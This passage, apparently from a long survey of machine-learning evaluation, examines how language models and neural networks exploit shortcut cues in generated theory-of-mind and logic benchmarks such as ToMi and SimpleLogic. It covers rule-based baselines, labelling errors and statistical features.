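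An extreme case is a generated story that mentions only one possible answer. Zhong and colleagues found that 58% of ExploreToM questions are about which room something is in. Naming the only room in the story, or the one it emphasizes most, is correct for 98% of these questions. If the story has only one room, this inference is sound and the question is too easy. The rule becomes a shortcut when a story mentions two rooms and the less prominent one is correct. Other counts, such as the number of rules in a generated logic problem, can also be cues.

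### Telltale words in recent story benchmarks

FANToM consists of conversations that a language model generated, with characters joining and leaving. Zhong and colleagues, who also calculated a mutual-information score for word cues, found two simple rules that work well on it:

- If the question asks whether a named person knows something, answer "yes" if the name appears in the relevant excerpt. This is correct 85% of the time.
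- If one of two options says that the text "does not provide" the information, choose the other. This is always correct.

The first rule is pure word matching. It probably works because people whose names appear usually take part in the conversation and so hear what the others say. It should fail when the others talk about somebody who has left the room. The second rule does not require reading the conversation.

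Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025), in *ToMATO*, tried to avoid such cues in another set of generated conversations. Each question asks what a character is thinking, and the wrong options are thoughts the same character had at other points in the conversation. Choosing the option that shares the most words with the question scored 36.8%, a little better than the 25% expected by chance, while people scored 87.3%. The best language model they tested scored 77.9%, far more than this kind of matching can explain, but some small models did worse than the matching rule on questions about mistaken beliefs.

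Of the words used in the answer options, 1.2% were significantly more or less common in correct options in ToMATO, compared with 4.5% in FANToM and 6.0% in ToMBench, whose stories were written by people. These percentages are hard to interpret. With a 5% significance threshold, the test can flag a few per cent of words by chance even if none of them is informative. The percentages also do not show how many questions the flagged words would help to answer.

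A pretrained model may also have learned word associations from ordinary text, such as that between keys and drawers. Drożdż and Heilbron tested this in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), using template-generated stories about someone tidying a room. They replaced the usual objects with invented words like "kel", or with unlikely things such as a volcano or happiness. Accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points, so familiar pairs of objects and places cannot explain the models' success.

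But this does not rule out matching words within the story. "Kel" still appears in both the story and the question, and in the sample stories the last sentence about an object always gives its final location. A model could find that sentence and copy the place, as in bAbI's task 1. Stories in which somebody moves a box with the object inside would better test whether models do more than match words.

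*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) controlled for mention count. In its stories, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it, with or without the first character seeing. Every story mentions each place twice, so counting mentions favours neither. Of 41 open language models, 14 still responded to whether the first character had seen the move. The most accurate models chose the right place 74.5% of the time, compared with 83% for people. Both models and people leaned more towards the object's old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", although neither phrase indicates what John saw.

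## The position and order of facts in false-belief stories

Trott and colleagues' stories, in which one character moves an object that another has put away, are based on the Sally-Anne test. Psychologists use this test to find out whether young children understand that people can have false beliefs. The child watches Sally put a marble in her basket and leave the room. Anne moves the marble to her box, and Sally comes back. The experimenter then asks where Sally will look for the marble. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move, but most children under three say the box. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the start, to check that the child followed the events.

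A *false-belief question* is a question about a character whose belief differs from the facts. A *first-order belief* is a belief about the world, such as Sally's belief about the marble. A *second-order belief* is a belief about someone else's belief, such as Anne's belief about what Sally believes. Psychologists test second-order beliefs with a longer story. Mary and John see an ice-cream van in a park, and Mary goes home. The seller then tells John that he is moving to the church, but on the way there the seller meets Mary and tells her too. John still thinks that Mary will go to the park for ice cream, because he does not know that the seller told her. Children of six or seven can correctly say where John thinks Mary will go.

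In both tests the answer depends on who was present when something changed. A generated story shows this through the order of a few stock sentences, so a program may be able to find the answer from that order alone.

### Three fixed orders of events

Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, turned both tests into bAbI-style stories. Later work calls the result ToM-bAbI, after "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe and want. Every story follows one of three templates, shown here in simplified wording:

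| True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Anne enters the kitchen | Anne enters the kitchen | Anne enters the kitchen |
| Sally enters the kitchen | Sally enters the kitchen | Sally enters the kitchen |
| Milk is in the fridge | Milk is in the fridge | Milk is in the fridge |
| | Sally exits | Sally exits |
| Anne moves the milk to the pantry | Anne moves the milk to the pantry | Anne moves the milk to the pantry |
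| | | Anne exits |
| | | Sally enters the kitchen |

All containers are transparent, so anyone who enters a room learns where the object is. In the third story Sally therefore knows that the milk is in the pantry, but Anne has left and does not know that Sally knows. There are four types of question, with these answers:

| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
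| Memory: where was the milk at the beginning? | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Reality: where is the milk really? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| First-order: where will Sally look for it? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Second-order: where does Anne think Sally will look? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

The benchmark has two versions. ToM-easy presents one of these short stories at a time. ToM joins several together, and its test stories have a single question at the end.

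Nematzadeh and colleagues tested four networks that had done well on bAbI. The best run of each scored 100% on ToM-easy but 82% to 94% on ToM, below the 95% pass mark. They concluded that the networks could not track inconsistent states of the world, such as where the milk is and where Sally thinks it is.

Another of their experiments suggests a simpler cause, that much of a memory network's difficulty was in finding the relevant part of a long text. In the false-belief stories of ToM, the network got only 5.1% of first-order questions right when it had room for 50 sentences, but 97.5% when it had room for ten, which is at most two of the short stories.

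### A program that never reads a name

The perfect scores on ToM-easy are also weak evidence of reasoning about beliefs. Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, wrote a short program that scores 100% on both versions without using any information about the characters. It looks for one keyword in the question and then follows the matching rule:

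1. If the question contains "beginning", give the place in the first sentence that locates the object.
2. If it contains "really", give the place in the last such sentence.
3. If it contains "look", check whether "exited" occurs after the sentence that says where the object is at the start. If it does not, give the object's last place. If it does, give the object's last place before the *last* "exited".
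4. If it contains "think", make the same check, but use the object's last place before the *first* "exited".

The first two rules do what a careful reader would do. The other two give correct answers to all six belief questions about the milk stories. Nobody exits in the true-belief story, so the program answers "pantry" to both questions. In the false-belief story, the only exit comes before Anne moves the milk, so the program answers "fridge" to both. The third story has one exit before the move and one after it. The program uses the last exit to answer "pantry" to the first-order question and the first exit to answer "fridge" to the second-order question.

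The program works because the number and position of the exits identify the template, and the template determines the answer. This is a shortcut, and it fails when the question is where Anne will look for the milk in the false-belief story. The program answers "fridge", as it does for Sally, although Anne moved the milk to the pantry herself. ToM-bAbI does not expose the mistake because its first-order question always concerns the character in Sally's role.

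Le and colleagues argue that the networks' high scores are unsurprising, since all of the networks can learn such rules. That ability does not show that they learned these particular rules. Nematzadeh and colleagues also inserted irrelevant sentences into the test stories, with a 10% chance of one before each original sentence. Accuracy on ToM-easy fell by 4 to 12 percentage points. The program skips irrelevant sentences, so the networks must have learned something more fragile, perhaps tied to a sentence's exact position.

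In a typical run on ToM-easy, the memory network had trouble with first-order questions. When Nematzadeh and colleagues deliberately mislabeled stories so that the false-belief and second-order false-belief templates had the same first-order answer, median accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Evidently, the network could tell true-belief stories from the rest, which requires only the word "exited", but had trouble telling the other two templates apart, which requires attention to the later events.

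### How ToMi removes the regularities

Le and colleagues designed the ToMi benchmark to prevent rules of this kind from working. In ToM-bAbI, each story type has its own generator, which produces recognizable patterns. ToMi uses one randomized generator for all story types. The generator records what each character believes as it writes a story, and this record determines the story's type.

Random generation would normally produce more stories of some types than others. To balance them, the program uses rejection sampling, which means generating stories and discarding any surplus. For example, if the target is 100 stories of each type and the program already has 100 true-belief stories, it discards any more of them until the other two types also reach 100.

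In the pseudo-code that Le and colleagues published, two main characters enter a room containing the object. In about half the stories, one of them moves the object and the other leaves, in random order. The rest have a longer sequence in which the character who left may return or go into a second room, and the mover may also leave. A third character may enter and leave at random points. The generator also inserts up to two statements of taste, such as that Oliver dislikes the kitchen, to make counting mentions less useful.

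In one sample story, Mila, Isla and Ava enter a closet, where an orange is in a blue container. Isla leaves for the garage, and then Ava moves the orange to a green bathtub. The table compares the correct answers, worked out from who saw what, with those of the rule program:

| Question | Correct answer | Rule program |
|---|---|---|
| Where was the orange in the beginning? | blue container | blue container |
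| Where is the orange? | green bathtub | green bathtub |
| Where will Isla look? | blue container | blue container |
| Where will Ava look? | green bathtub | blue container |
| Where does Ava think Isla will look? | blue container | blue container |
| Where does Isla think Ava will look? | blue container | blue container |

The program answers incorrectly about Ava because it cannot distinguish her from Isla. Whenever two characters believe the object is in different places, the program must be wrong about at least one of them.

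Extra characters cause other problems. In another sample story, someone leaves the room before the object appears, so the second-order rule, applied literally, searches for the object before that first exit and finds nothing.

### Scoring whole stories

ToM-bAbI asks only one question about each generated story. A network that is right about Sally's belief in one story and about reality in another might never be right about both in the same story. ToMi therefore asks all six questions about every story. It scores them by *joint accuracy*, the share of stories for which every answer is correct:

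*Acc*_J = (1/|*S*|) Σ_{*s* in *S*} Π_{*q* in *Q_s*} 1(*â_q* = *a_q*).

Here *S* is the set of stories, *Q_s* is the set of questions about story *s*, *a_q* is the correct answer and *â_q* is the model's answer. The term 1(…) equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so one wrong answer makes that story's product 0.

Suppose two models each answer 18 questions about three stories and make three mistakes. One model makes all three in the same story, and the other makes one in each story. Both have an average accuracy of 83%, but their joint accuracies are 67% and 0%, because joint accuracy counts a story only if every answer is correct. The rule program would get no credit for the orange story, despite answering five of its six questions correctly.

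Le and colleagues tested the rule program and three networks on ToMi. The relation network examines every pair of sentences together with the question. Scores are percentages. Le and colleagues did not break down the program's score by question type.

| | Rule program | Memory network | Relation network | Entity network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all questions | 77.5 | 77.2 | 86.0 | 90.6 |
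| Joint accuracy | 36.5 | 44.3 | 57.4 | 66.8 |
| Memory | | 98.9 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Reality | | 93.4 | 100 | 100 |
| First-order, no false belief | | 85.5 | 96.4 | 94.3 |
| First-order, false belief | | 12.6 | 10.4 | 55.0 |
| Second-order, no false belief | | 82.7 | 95.4 | 85.1 |
| Second-order, false belief | | 17.3 | 17.8 | 36.6 |

The program no longer scores 100%, which shows that its rules don't always work on stories from the new generator. Le and colleagues note that a more elaborate set of rules could solve ToMi, but it would have to take the characters into account.

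The averages greatly understate the networks' difficulty with the other questions, because memory and reality questions are easy and make up a third of the total. The memory network and the rule program have almost the same average, but the network's joint accuracy is about eight points higher, so its mistakes must be concentrated in fewer stories.

### Scores far below guessing

Sap, Le Bras and colleagues point out in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) that every ToMi question has two possible answers, the object's original place and its final place. A model choosing between them at random would get about half the false-belief questions right. The memory network got 12.6% of the first-order ones right and the relation network 10.4%, so both must have systematically preferred the wrong place.

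In a false-belief question, the wrong answer is the object's real location. A model that always named the object's current location would score 100% on reality questions, 100% on questions about true beliefs and 0% on questions about false ones. The relation network's first-order results are close to this pattern. It probably followed a similar rule, since few others would produce such low scores, but Le and colleagues do not list its wrong answers. Sap and colleagues suggest that GPT-3, an early large language model, also tended to answer with the latest location when it had only a few examples to learn from.

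This shortcut differs from the rule program, which correctly predicts that Isla will go to the blue container. The shortcut ignores the exits as well as the names. Memory questions are an exception, and all three networks answered nearly all of them correctly. The networks had apparently learned to give the original place when the question asked about the beginning, and the current place for almost everything else.

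The shortcut of always naming the object's current place often gives the right answer because balancing the story types does not balance the answers. In a false-belief story, only one of the two main characters is wrong about where the object is, and in the other two types neither is. With equal numbers of each type, only one first-order question in six should concern a false belief. The share is slightly higher in a corrected version of ToMi from *Textual Time Travel* (Arodi and Cheung, 2021), where 424 of 1,995 first-order test questions concern a false belief. The shortcut would answer 79% of those 1,995 questions correctly.

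The entity network's 55.0% is harder to interpret. It is close to the score expected from guessing between two places, but the network may also have tracked the characters' beliefs in some stories and answered with the object's current place in others. Le and colleagues take its lead over the other networks as a sign that a design built to track the state of the world helps. The second-order scores are even harder to interpret because many of the labels are wrong.

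### When the label is wrong

Arodi and Cheung noticed the errors while examining their model's mistakes. In one story, Liam leaves a bedroom before Hunter moves a pineapple from a green cupboard to a blue pantry. Liam should think that Hunter will look in the cupboard, but the labeled answer is the pantry. The generator had not correctly updated its record of beliefs when a character left before the move or entered a different room. The question of where Isla thinks Ava will look has the same form, so its label may also be wrong. If so, the rule program would lose a point for a correct answer.

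Sap and colleagues found the same kind of error when they generated their own ToMi stories from the published code. Some answers to false-belief questions reflected what an all-knowing observer would believe. Removing the affected questions cut the training set from 5,994 to 5,190 and the development set from 5,994 to 5,170.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in the released test set by recording who saw each event and calculating the answers to all 1,998 second-order questions. These answers matched the labels of all 550 questions tagged "ToM", apparently those about false beliefs, but only 68.0% of the 1,448 tagged "no-ToM". About 463 labels are therefore probably wrong.

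If all 463 are really false-belief questions, the total is about 1,013. This is close to the 1,036 second-order false-belief questions that Arodi and Cheung counted after they corrected the generator and produced a new test set. By either estimate, nearly half of ToMi's second-order false-belief questions have the wrong answer and count as true-belief questions.

Such labelling errors can look like reasoning failures in two ways. During testing, a network that correctly works out Liam's belief is marked wrong. During training, the network receives inconsistent labels, because one false-belief question is correctly labelled with the old place and a similar one is mislabelled with the new place. Training then penalizes the network for tracking beliefs correctly, which may lower its accuracy even on correctly labelled questions. The effect on training probably matters more for the false-belief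 rows of the results table, since most of the mislabelled questions were filed as true-belief ones.

The entity network's results fit this explanation. It answered 36.6% of second-order false-belief questions correctly on the original data, and 89% after Arodi and Cheung retrained it on the corrected data. Its score on first-order false-belief questions rose much less, from 55.0% to 68%. The comparison is not exact because the stories and training runs differed, but much of the apparent difficulty with nested beliefs probably came from the labels.

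Arodi and Cheung found the errors only in second-order questions, so the errors cannot directly explain the very low first-order scores of the memory and relation networks. Both networks still did poorly on false-belief questions in the corrected data.

### A position rule that does use names

Arodi and Cheung then gave the entity network the more elaborate kind of rule that Le and colleagues had predicted. Their version saves a copy of the network's memory after every sentence and goes back to an earlier copy before answering. For a first-order question, it uses the copy from when the character left for good, and for a second-order question, the copy from the earlier of the two characters' exits. A character who leaves and comes back counts as having stayed until the end.

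With this rule, accuracy on false-belief questions rose to 94% for first-order and 95% for second-order beliefs. In the orange story, the rule goes back to Isla's exit for the question of where she will look and to the end of the story for the question about Ava, so it answers both correctly.

The position rule can still fail on a valid story. In ToM-bAbI's second-order template, Sally returns to the kitchen, so the rule treats her as present throughout. Anne's exit then counts as the earlier one, and by that point the milk is in the pantry. The rule implies that Anne expects Sally to look in the pantry, but Anne never saw Sally return and should expect her to look in the fridge. The rule alone therefore selects the wrong moment, although the trained network might compensate when it reads the saved memory.

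### Ambiguous stories and missing controls

Even a correctly labelled ToMi question can be unclear. In *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023), Sclar, Kumar and colleagues describe a template in which Oliver and Ethan are in a front yard and an object is in a basket. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver moves the object to another container. ToMi's expected answer is that Ethan thinks the object is still in the basket.

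In a study with 20 people, 80% gave this answer when the object was a hat and the new container was a box, but only 20% did when the object was an apple and the new container was a pantry. The story does not give the pantry's location, and people may reasonably assume that it is in the kitchen, where Ethan could see the apple. To reach ToMi's answer, a reader must infer that the containers are in the front yard because Oliver moves the object while he is there. The study was small, but the 60-point difference suggests that some "wrong" answers reflect ordinary knowledge about houses. Sclar and colleagues removed the ambiguity by adding sentences that give each container's room, and they also corrected the second-order labels.

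ToMi still has regularities that a model can learn. Sclar and colleagues wrote three sets of 100 stories that use the same kinds of sentences as ToMi but have new structures. They tested Arodi and Cheung's network and a version of GPT-3, both trained on ToMi, on these stories.

| Test stories | Arodi and Cheung's network | GPT-3 trained on ToMi |
|---|---|---|
| Original ToMi | 92.3 | 98.5 |
| Two false-belief episodes joined together | 49 | 51 |
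| Three active characters | 65 | 68 |
| Several moves among four containers | 78 | 32 |

The new stories are more complex, which may explain part of the drop. But GPT-4, a stronger language model with no special training on ToMi, scored 97% on the last set, so these stories can be answered. The trained GPT-3 had probably learned rules that suit ToMi's event sequences.

Second-order questions can also be easier than they look. You et al. counted how many different events determine the beliefs in each question. The question of where Ava thinks Isla will look involves two events, because Ava's own belief comes from moving the orange and Isla's comes from seeing it in the container earlier. But where Isla thinks Ava will look depends only on what Isla last saw. Only 36.2% of ToMi's second-order questions require two events. For the rest, a model can ignore the second name and report the first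 character's own belief. The problem is more severe in Hi-ToM, which nests up to four beliefs, since Zhong et al. scored 95% on it with one simple rule.

Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, add that ToMi does not make clear what each character can perceive. Published descriptions of the benchmark disagree on this point. Sclar and colleagues describe the containers as opaque and say that a character knows the new location only if present for the move. Arodi and Cheung say that a character who returns to the room learns the new location, as in ToM-bAbI, where the containers are transparent. A model whose assumption differs from the benchmark's can reason correctly from the story and still get the wrong answer.

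Gandhi and colleagues also criticize how much a reader has to remember and the lack of control conditions, which are versions of a test that isolate one possible cause of error. ToMi's memory and reality questions test where the object was and where it is now, but not who saw it being moved. If a model answers that Isla will look in the bathtub, the error may come from losing track of the fact that she left or from failing to infer what her absence implies. Asking whether Isla was in the closet when Ava moved the orange would help to separate these causes.

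In their own benchmark, BigToM, Gandhi and colleagues state whether a character notices a change. They also include control stories in which the event changes nothing relevant. In one story, a coworker swaps the oat milk in a barista's pitcher for almond milk. In the control, a musician starts playing instead, and the barista's belief about the milk should stay the same.

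## Statistical cues in generated logic problems

To answer questions about a bAbI or ToMi story, a model has to learn rules that the story never states, such as that an object goes where its holder goes. Generated logic problems state their rules in the text, and the rules change from one problem to the next. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, built the RuleTaker benchmark to find out whether transformers can learn to apply such rules. One of its problems includes these sentences:

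- Bob is big.
- Big people are rough.
- All rough people are green.

The model has to decide whether "Bob is green" is true. Bob is big, therefore rough, therefore green. The proof applies two rules, so the problem has a *depth* of 2. Any statement that does not follow from the facts and rules counts as false.

Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, on problems up to depth 3. It scored 99.3% on new problems of the same kind and 97.6% on problems of depth 5. They concluded that transformers can reliably imitate the answers of a formal reasoning program, but left open whether the network is reasoning.

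One test of a model trained on problems up to depth 5 was to delete sentences one at a time from problems with a provable answer. When the deleted sentence was irrelevant to the proof, the model kept its answer over 99% of the time. When the proof needed the sentence, the model correctly changed its answer to false only 81% of the time and otherwise still answered "true". So the model mostly depended on the right sentences, but not as strictly as a logical procedure would.

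According to *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021), RuleTaker contains only the easiest types of deductive problem, and models trained on it do worse on harder ones. But a later study found that transformers can also fail on very easy problems if they come from a different generator.

### SimpleLogic

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), the problems are simpler than RuleTaker's. They are all about one person, Alice, and have four parts:

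- The facts list properties that Alice has.
- The rules have one to three conditions and one conclusion, as in "If smart and cautious, then sad".
- The query asks whether Alice has a certain property.
- The label is true if this follows from the facts and rules, and false otherwise.

A problem uses 5 to 30 properties from a list of 150 adjectives, has at most four times as many rules as properties, and has a depth of 0 to 6. The meanings of the adjectives are irrelevant. Even so, there are about 10³⁶⁰ possible problems, according to a talk by one of the researchers, Van den Broeck (2023), *AI can learn from data. But can it learn to reason?*

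A simple procedure called *forward chaining* solves all of them. It applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats this until the queried property appears or nothing new can be added. One published example has 66 rules and asks whether Alice is dull:

| Round | New properties | Rule that leads to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | shiny, tender, lonely | |
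| 1 | tame, hypocritical, homely | If shiny, then tame |
| 2 | friendly, helpless, perfect, proud | If tame, then friendly |
| 3 | dull, among others | If friendly, then dull |

The label is true and the depth is 3.

Zhang and colleagues first showed that BERT is large enough for this procedure. They set its weights by hand so that the first of its 12 layers converts the text into a list of rules and each later layer performs a round of forward chaining. In each round, every condition of a rule looks for a matching conclusion that has already been proved. It receives a value between 0.8 and 1 if it finds one, and between 0 and 0.2 if not. The layer then adds up the values of the three conditions to get *s*, and calculates

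10 × [ReLU(*s* − 2.3) − ReLU(*s* − 2.4)],

where ReLU(*x*) is *x* for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. If all three conditions hold, *s* is at least 2.4 and the result is 1, so the conclusion is proved. If one condition fails, *s* is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. Rules with fewer conditions get dummy conditions that always hold.

This hand-built BERT solved every SimpleLogic problem up to depth 10. The network is therefore large enough for these problems, but a trained BERT may still fail if training doesn't find suitable weights.

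### Two generators for the same problems

Picking SimpleLogic problems uniformly at random would give almost no variety in size, because over 99.99% of them would have 30 properties and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two other generators.

*Rule-Priority* first picks how many properties, facts and rules to use. It then chooses the facts, rules and query at random and computes the label by forward chaining.

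*Label-Priority* first labels each property true or false at random, then chooses facts and rules that agree with these labels. Suppose B, C, E and F are true, and A and D are false. The generator can make B and C facts and add the rules "if B, then E" and "if B and C, then F". It can also add "if A and B, then D", because A is false. But it cannot add "if B, then D", because that would make D true.

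Zhang and colleagues state that both generators cover the whole problem space, though each produces some problems more often than others. The researchers generated 560,000 problems with each, spread evenly over the seven depths, and trained BERT to predict the label. The table shows percentage accuracy at each depth. The altered version of Label-Priority gives queries more alternative proofs on average.

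| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
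| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered Label-Priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

At depth 6, the model trained on Rule-Priority problems scored 95.5% on problems of that kind but only 57.3% on the other kind. Training on both kinds did not solve this, since the model then scored 55.2% on the altered version.

Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated the main experiment and got 95.9% and 50.0% at depth 6. They also noticed that false problems become more common at greater depths, so even 57.3% may be no better than the majority-answer baseline.

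### Why the number of rules predicts the label

Zhang and colleagues explain these results with *statistical features*, which are numbers that summarize a problem and correlate with its label. The simplest is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make a new property provable but can never undo an existing proof, a principle called the *monotonicity of entailment*. With the same facts and properties, a problem with more rules is therefore more likely to be true. In the Rule-Priority data, 49.9% of problems with 38 rules are true, compared with 92.7% of those with 80. A model that only counted rules would have correctly predicted that Alice is dull.

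The correlation also exists in Label-Priority problems but follows a different pattern, so a model that learns it from one generator will make mistakes on the other.

Zhang and colleagues expect this correlation in any dataset not deliberately built to prevent it. But monotonicity does not hold for every kind of logic. Some RuleTaker problems contain rules like "If someone is a bird and not abnormal then they can fly". An extra rule that makes the bird abnormal would undo the proof that it can fly. RuleTaker also has equal numbers of true and false questions about each set of facts and rules, so the number of rules should not help predict the answer, even in problems without negation.

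Another statistical feature is the *branching factor*, which is the average number of properties per rule, with each fact counted as a rule that has one property:

*b* = (number of facts + total length of all rules) / (number of facts + number of rules).

The length of a rule seems to include its conclusion, since the reported values are too high for a count of conditions alone. For example, a problem with two facts and three rules of lengths 2, 3 and 4 has a branching factor of (2 + 9)/5 = 2.2. A high branching factor makes a true label less likely, because rules with more conditions are harder to satisfy. Features can also be combined, and Zhang and colleagues argue that there are too many to list.

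### Removing one feature

To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues created a balanced version of Rule-Priority in which half of the problems with any given number of rules are true. Simply discarding surplus true or false problems would distort the data, leaving only 339 of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules but 6,822 of the 6,860 with 38 rules. The generator therefore has to produce extra problems before the surplus is discarded.

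If a fraction *p* of the problems with a certain feature value are true, balancing them leaves a fraction 2 × min(*p*, 1 − *p*). Keeping their original number therefore requires generating at least

*k* = 1 / [2 × min(*p*, 1 − *p*)]

times as many problems. For 80 rules, *k* is nearly 7. Balancing all problems with up to 110 rules would have required over 100 times the data, or about 56 million problems. Zhang and colleagues stopped at 80 rules, which covers 90% of the data and required ten times as many problems.

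The table shows accuracy at depth 6.

| Trained on | Rule-Priority | Balanced Rule-Priority | Label-Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced Rule-Priority | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the first model must have been using the number of rules, because it lost 7.2 points on the balanced problems. But the second model also scored 2.6 points lower on the balanced problems, although it had trained on them, so they are probably a little harder. This may explain some of the first model's loss, which would leave about 5 points due to rule counting.

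Balancing to remove the rule-count feature raised accuracy on Label-Priority from 57.3% to 68.1%. When Enström and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 57.2%. Most of the failure remained both times, so rule counting can explain only part of it.

Removing several features together quickly becomes expensive. Zhang and colleagues calculated the cost for one combination of values:

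| Rule-Priority problems with | Share that are true | Data needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts and a branching factor of 2.65–2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times |
| 15 facts, the same branching factor and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

Other combinations may be even more unbalanced, so these figures are minimums. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all statistical features is computationally infeasible. But the heavy computation comes from generating problems at random and discarding most of them, and a generator can avoid much of it by building matching true and false problems from the start.

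### A shortcut or an imperfect algorithm?

Zhang and colleagues argue that BERT has not learned to reason, because the correct procedure is the same for both generators and a model that had learned it would do well on both. Their argument shows that BERT has not learned the complete procedure, but BERT may have learned part of it.

The model trained on Rule-Priority scored at least 96% on Label-Priority problems up to depth 3, but its accuracy fell steadily at greater depths. Counting the rules in each problem would be very unlikely to produce such high scores on problems from another generator. The model may have learned to chain about three rules and to rely on statistical features when a proof was longer. Those features would help it on Rule-Priority problems but mislead it on Label-Priority problems.

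The model trained on Label-Priority problems, by contrast, scored only 66.9% on Rule-Priority problems when the proof took one rule and 53.0% when it took two, but 69.2% at depth 6. If it had learned a procedure that works for only a few steps, it should have done worst on the longest proofs, so it more likely learned something specific to Label-Priority problems. The higher score at depth 6 may reflect the larger share of false problems there.

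A neural network can also learn an algorithm and a shortcut at the same time. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained small transformers to decide which points in a graph are connected, a task much like chaining rules with one condition each. A two-layer model was almost perfect on new random graphs of 20 points but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains of ten points.

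In a simplified transformer, the trained weights combined two methods. One follows the links from point to point. The other counts each point's links and treats two well-linked points as connected, which is usually right in random networks but wrong when the points are in separate clusters.

Ye and colleagues also proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers and no negative weights can follow paths of at most 3^*L* links. Training examples with longer paths favor the counting method, because the model cannot solve them by following links. When the researchers removed these examples, an ordinary two-layer transformer learned to solve the separate chains as well.

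This explanation does not directly apply to SimpleLogic, since the hand-built BERT can solve every problem in it. It could still apply if BERT learns only a procedure that works for a few steps during training. Training BERT only on shallow problems, then testing it on shallow problems from both generators, would help show whether this is the case.

The choice of generator also mattered in another path-finding task. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), a model trained on a balanced mix of easy and hard searches solved nearly all test problems from three generators. Its training problems required looking up to 12 steps ahead, and it could also solve problems requiring 13 or 14 steps, but no more. A model can therefore learn a method that works across generators but still fails on longer problems.

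### Beyond BERT and beyond one-word answers

Van den Broeck's talk lists both BERT and T5, another pretrained transformer, as models for these tests. He argues that bigger transformers would not solve the problem, because they are already 99% accurate on their training distribution. Presumably he means that training has little left to correct when a model makes so few errors, as Lai and colleagues suggested for word matching. But this argument applies to models that learn only from the labels, and training a model to write out the proof gives it more to learn from.

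Enström and colleagues tried this with BART, a pretrained transformer that generates text. One version wrote the whole proof before giving the label. Another wrote one step at a time, choosing a rule to apply, while an ordinary program checked the step and added the conclusion to the facts. The table shows accuracy at depth 6 after training on Rule-Priority:

| Model | Output | Rule-Priority | Label-Priority |
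|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Label only | 95.9 | 50.0 |
| BART | Whole proof, then label | 78.1 | 63.4 |
| BART with checker | One step at a time | 99.97 | 100 |

Enström and colleagues conclude that the whole-proof version still learned shortcuts. Part of their evidence is that it did better on other problems when they trained it on the balanced data. But the gap between the two generators shrank from 46 points to 15. The version was much less accurate than BERT on the kind of problem it was trained on, so it may have just been bad at writing proofs.

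The version with the checker scored above 99.8% overall for every combination of training and test data. At each step the model has to name a rule that applies, and the number of rules in the problem does not indicate which one. The checker also helps by tracking what has been proved and prompting the model again if a rule does not apply. The few remaining errors were often near misses, such as writing "courageous" when the rule said "fearless".

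Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) got similar results without a checker in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*. Their problems give five rules, such as A → B and B → C, and ask whether another rule follows from them. In an early version, false problems always contained one more distinct letter than true ones. A two-layer transformer trained only on the labels learned to count the distinct letters.

The researchers then changed the generator so that a true and a false problem could have the same five rules. For example, the rules A → B, B → C, C → K, D → E and E → F imply that A leads to K, but not that A leads to F. This removed the shortcut, but even a six-layer model trained only on the labels did not learn the intended inference. It memorized its 150,000 training examples and did little better than guessing on new ones. A two-layer model that learned to write out the chain reached about 100%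 accuracy after training on roughly 4,000 examples, though many training runs failed.

A model can also learn to write out steps when training rewards only its final answer. In that setting, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) found that adding simple examples to the training data made a transformer more accurate on complex chains.

Large language models can be tested without any training on the generator. Roy, M and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, generated SimpleLogic-style problems up to depth 11, with either ordinary adjectives or strings of random characters:

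| Model | Adjectives | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, not trained on the task | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, not trained on the task | 93 | 65 |
| BERT, trained on 40,000 problems | 71 | 61 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 40,000 problems | 73 | 53 |

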